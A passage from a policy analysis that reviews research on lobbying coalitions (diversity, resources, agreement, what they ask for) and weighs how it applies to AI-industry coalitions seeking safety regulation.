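Government agencies may respond to coalitions differently than legislators do. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined joint comments on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. The agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different types of organisation, but not from coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Larger and better-funded coalitions had more influence, whereas Lorenz found that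 size was a disadvantage in congressional committees. This is possibly because larger coalitions can write more detailed comments, which are more useful to officials drafting a rule than to committee chairs deciding which bills to take up.

Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on issues with low salience. This is consistent with Junk's seemingly opposite result, which concerns how much diversity adds to coalitions' influence rather than how much influence they have.

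Agreement within a coalition matters as well as its membership. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced US federal rules when their members agreed and when some could supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office reviewed before agencies issued them, and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. They had argued that lobbying would be most influential when the groups agreed. AI developers could supply technical information, but the Forum's members do not agree on the main question, whether a public authority should be able to stop a release.

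Lorenz's method would count the Forum's six members as very few interests because they are all large technology companies. A committee chair would learn little about anyone else's opinion from their statements, even unanimous ones. The Partnership on AI's membership is much more varied, but it mostly publishes guidance. The supporters of Illinois's audit law more closely resembled the coalitions that succeed in these studies, since they included two developers and an advocacy group, Secure AI. The law passed, but one success is weak evidence that varied membership helps.

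Resources and diversity can reinforce each other. *Power to the partner* (Dwidar) uses data on comments from more than 12,000 organisations. Groups that represent minorities did not gain significantly more influence simply by lobbying in coalitions, but they did when they had more elite partners. A safety charity might similarly gain influence by working with a large developer. The developer would gain an ally with no products to sell, which is useful to a company that critics accuse of regulatory capture.

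### What members give up to agree

Coalitions with diverse members take longer to agree on a position. Honeycutt and colleagues warned that a coalition with too little diversity may lack ideas and resources, while one with too much may fail to agree even on which problem to address. In their survey, Pennsylvania's team of ten organisations scored the clarity of its decision-making at 2.1 out of 5, while California's team of twenty scored its own at 4.1. A larger group can evidently run well if it has a clear procedure.

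Diversity may sometimes make members work harder. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with members from both parties if they think bipartisan support makes success more likely. A group that expects to lose has little reason to spend its money and reputation on the campaign.

The main drawback of diversity for a coalition seeking binding rules is that it has to ask for less. In a hypothetical example, three AI companies would accept rules up to a strictness of 8, 6 and 5 on a ten-point scale. If each has a veto, the strictest rule they can jointly request is 5. If a fourth company that will accept only 2 joins with the same veto, the request falls to 2. Even if the fourth company's support raised the chance of success from 25% to 40%, the expected strictness would fall from 1.25 to 0.8, counting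 failure as 0.

Suppose instead that a charity joins the original three companies and refuses to endorse any rule below 4. The coalition can still ask for 5, and it now represents an interest that the fourth company would not have added. A coalition that wants a strict law should therefore be more eager to recruit insurers, hospitals, unions and charities than to recruit every developer. Standard-setting bodies have more need to recruit every developer, because a safety test protects the public better when all developers use it. One organization would therefore struggle both to lobby for strict laws and to set standards well.

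This may be a reason for the Forum to stay out of lobbying. If it took positions by consensus, Meta could limit the joint request to what Meta would accept, and Anthropic might then have to choose between the Forum's position and its own stricter one. Lobbying separately lets companies ask for stricter rules than other members would accept.

### What coalitions ask for

Much less research examines what coalitions ask for than whether they win. The most direct evidence comes from *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021), which studies groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Such groups often neglect people who are disadvantaged in more than one way, such as poor women. The study examined the groups' comments on federal rules between 2004 and 2014, and found that they were significantly more likely to speak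 up for these people in coalitions than alone. The influence of that advocacy depended on features such as the variety of organisations involved, so working in a coalition was not enough by itself.

Organisations may therefore make requests together that they would not make alone. Similarly, an AI company might find it easier to endorse a strict bill alongside four competitors than to endorse it first, because its investors could not complain that it had singled itself out. But Dwidar's groups may have formed coalitions to make requests they already had in mind, in which case the coalitions did not change their aims. The requests also would place little burden on the groups, since any new duties would fall on agencies or the businesses those agencies regulate.

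Organisations can advocate without seeking a law, as studies of homeless services show. *Keeping the Lights On* (Mosley, 2012) reported that homeless service providers that depended on government money advocated mainly to obtain resources and promote their own organisations, and much less to change policy. They also avoided confrontation because they wanted officials to see them as legitimate partners. *Inclusivity & innovation in homeless services* (Davis and Mosley, 2018) described meaningful engagement in advocacy as rare among the homelessness networks.

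AI companies don't depend on federal grants in the same way, but they want officials' goodwill because the government can restrict their exports, buy their products and give them early information about threats. A coalition that meets officials regularly to discuss model tests would give its members more access to government, but it might become reluctant to criticise officials for failing to regulate and make fewer demands of them.

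*An Examination of Two Policy Networks Involved in Advancing Smokefree Policy Initiatives* compares health coalitions' campaigns for binding rules in Missouri's two largest metropolitan areas. The Kansas City campaign, which began in 2006, won smoke-free policies in 22 of 23 surrounding communities. The St Louis campaign had a federal grant but failed to win a comprehensive policy. This is another reason not to rely on money as a predictor, although the two areas differed in other ways.

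The smoke-free campaigners mostly asked for rules that other people would have to follow. The table compares the coalitions by who would have borne the burden of their proposals.

| Coalition | What it mainly sought | Who would bear the cost or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Homelessness networks | Resources for services | Government |
| Health insurance coalitions | Wider insurance coverage | Mostly governments, insurers and employers |
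| Smoke-free campaigns | Limits on smoking in shared places | Businesses and smokers |
| Groups representing minorities | Federal rules that helped their constituents | Agencies and the organisations they regulate |
| US Climate Action Partnership | A cap on emissions | Large emitters, including its own members |

Only the climate partnership is close to an AI safety coalition lobbying for a safety law. In the other cases, success would benefit members or the people they served, and somebody else would pay for it. This difference is the main limit on applying the research to AI. An advocacy employee might help a homelessness network ask for money more often, but one at the Forum could just as easily ask Congress for an antitrust exemption or a federal law that removed companies' duties under state law.

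The findings on whether coalitions win probably apply better to AI safety coalitions than the findings on whether they lobby or what they ask for. A committee chair has reason to welcome broad support whether or not the supporters would have to obey the law. She may find a company's support more persuasive if the law would impose costs on it, unless its rivals would bear higher costs.
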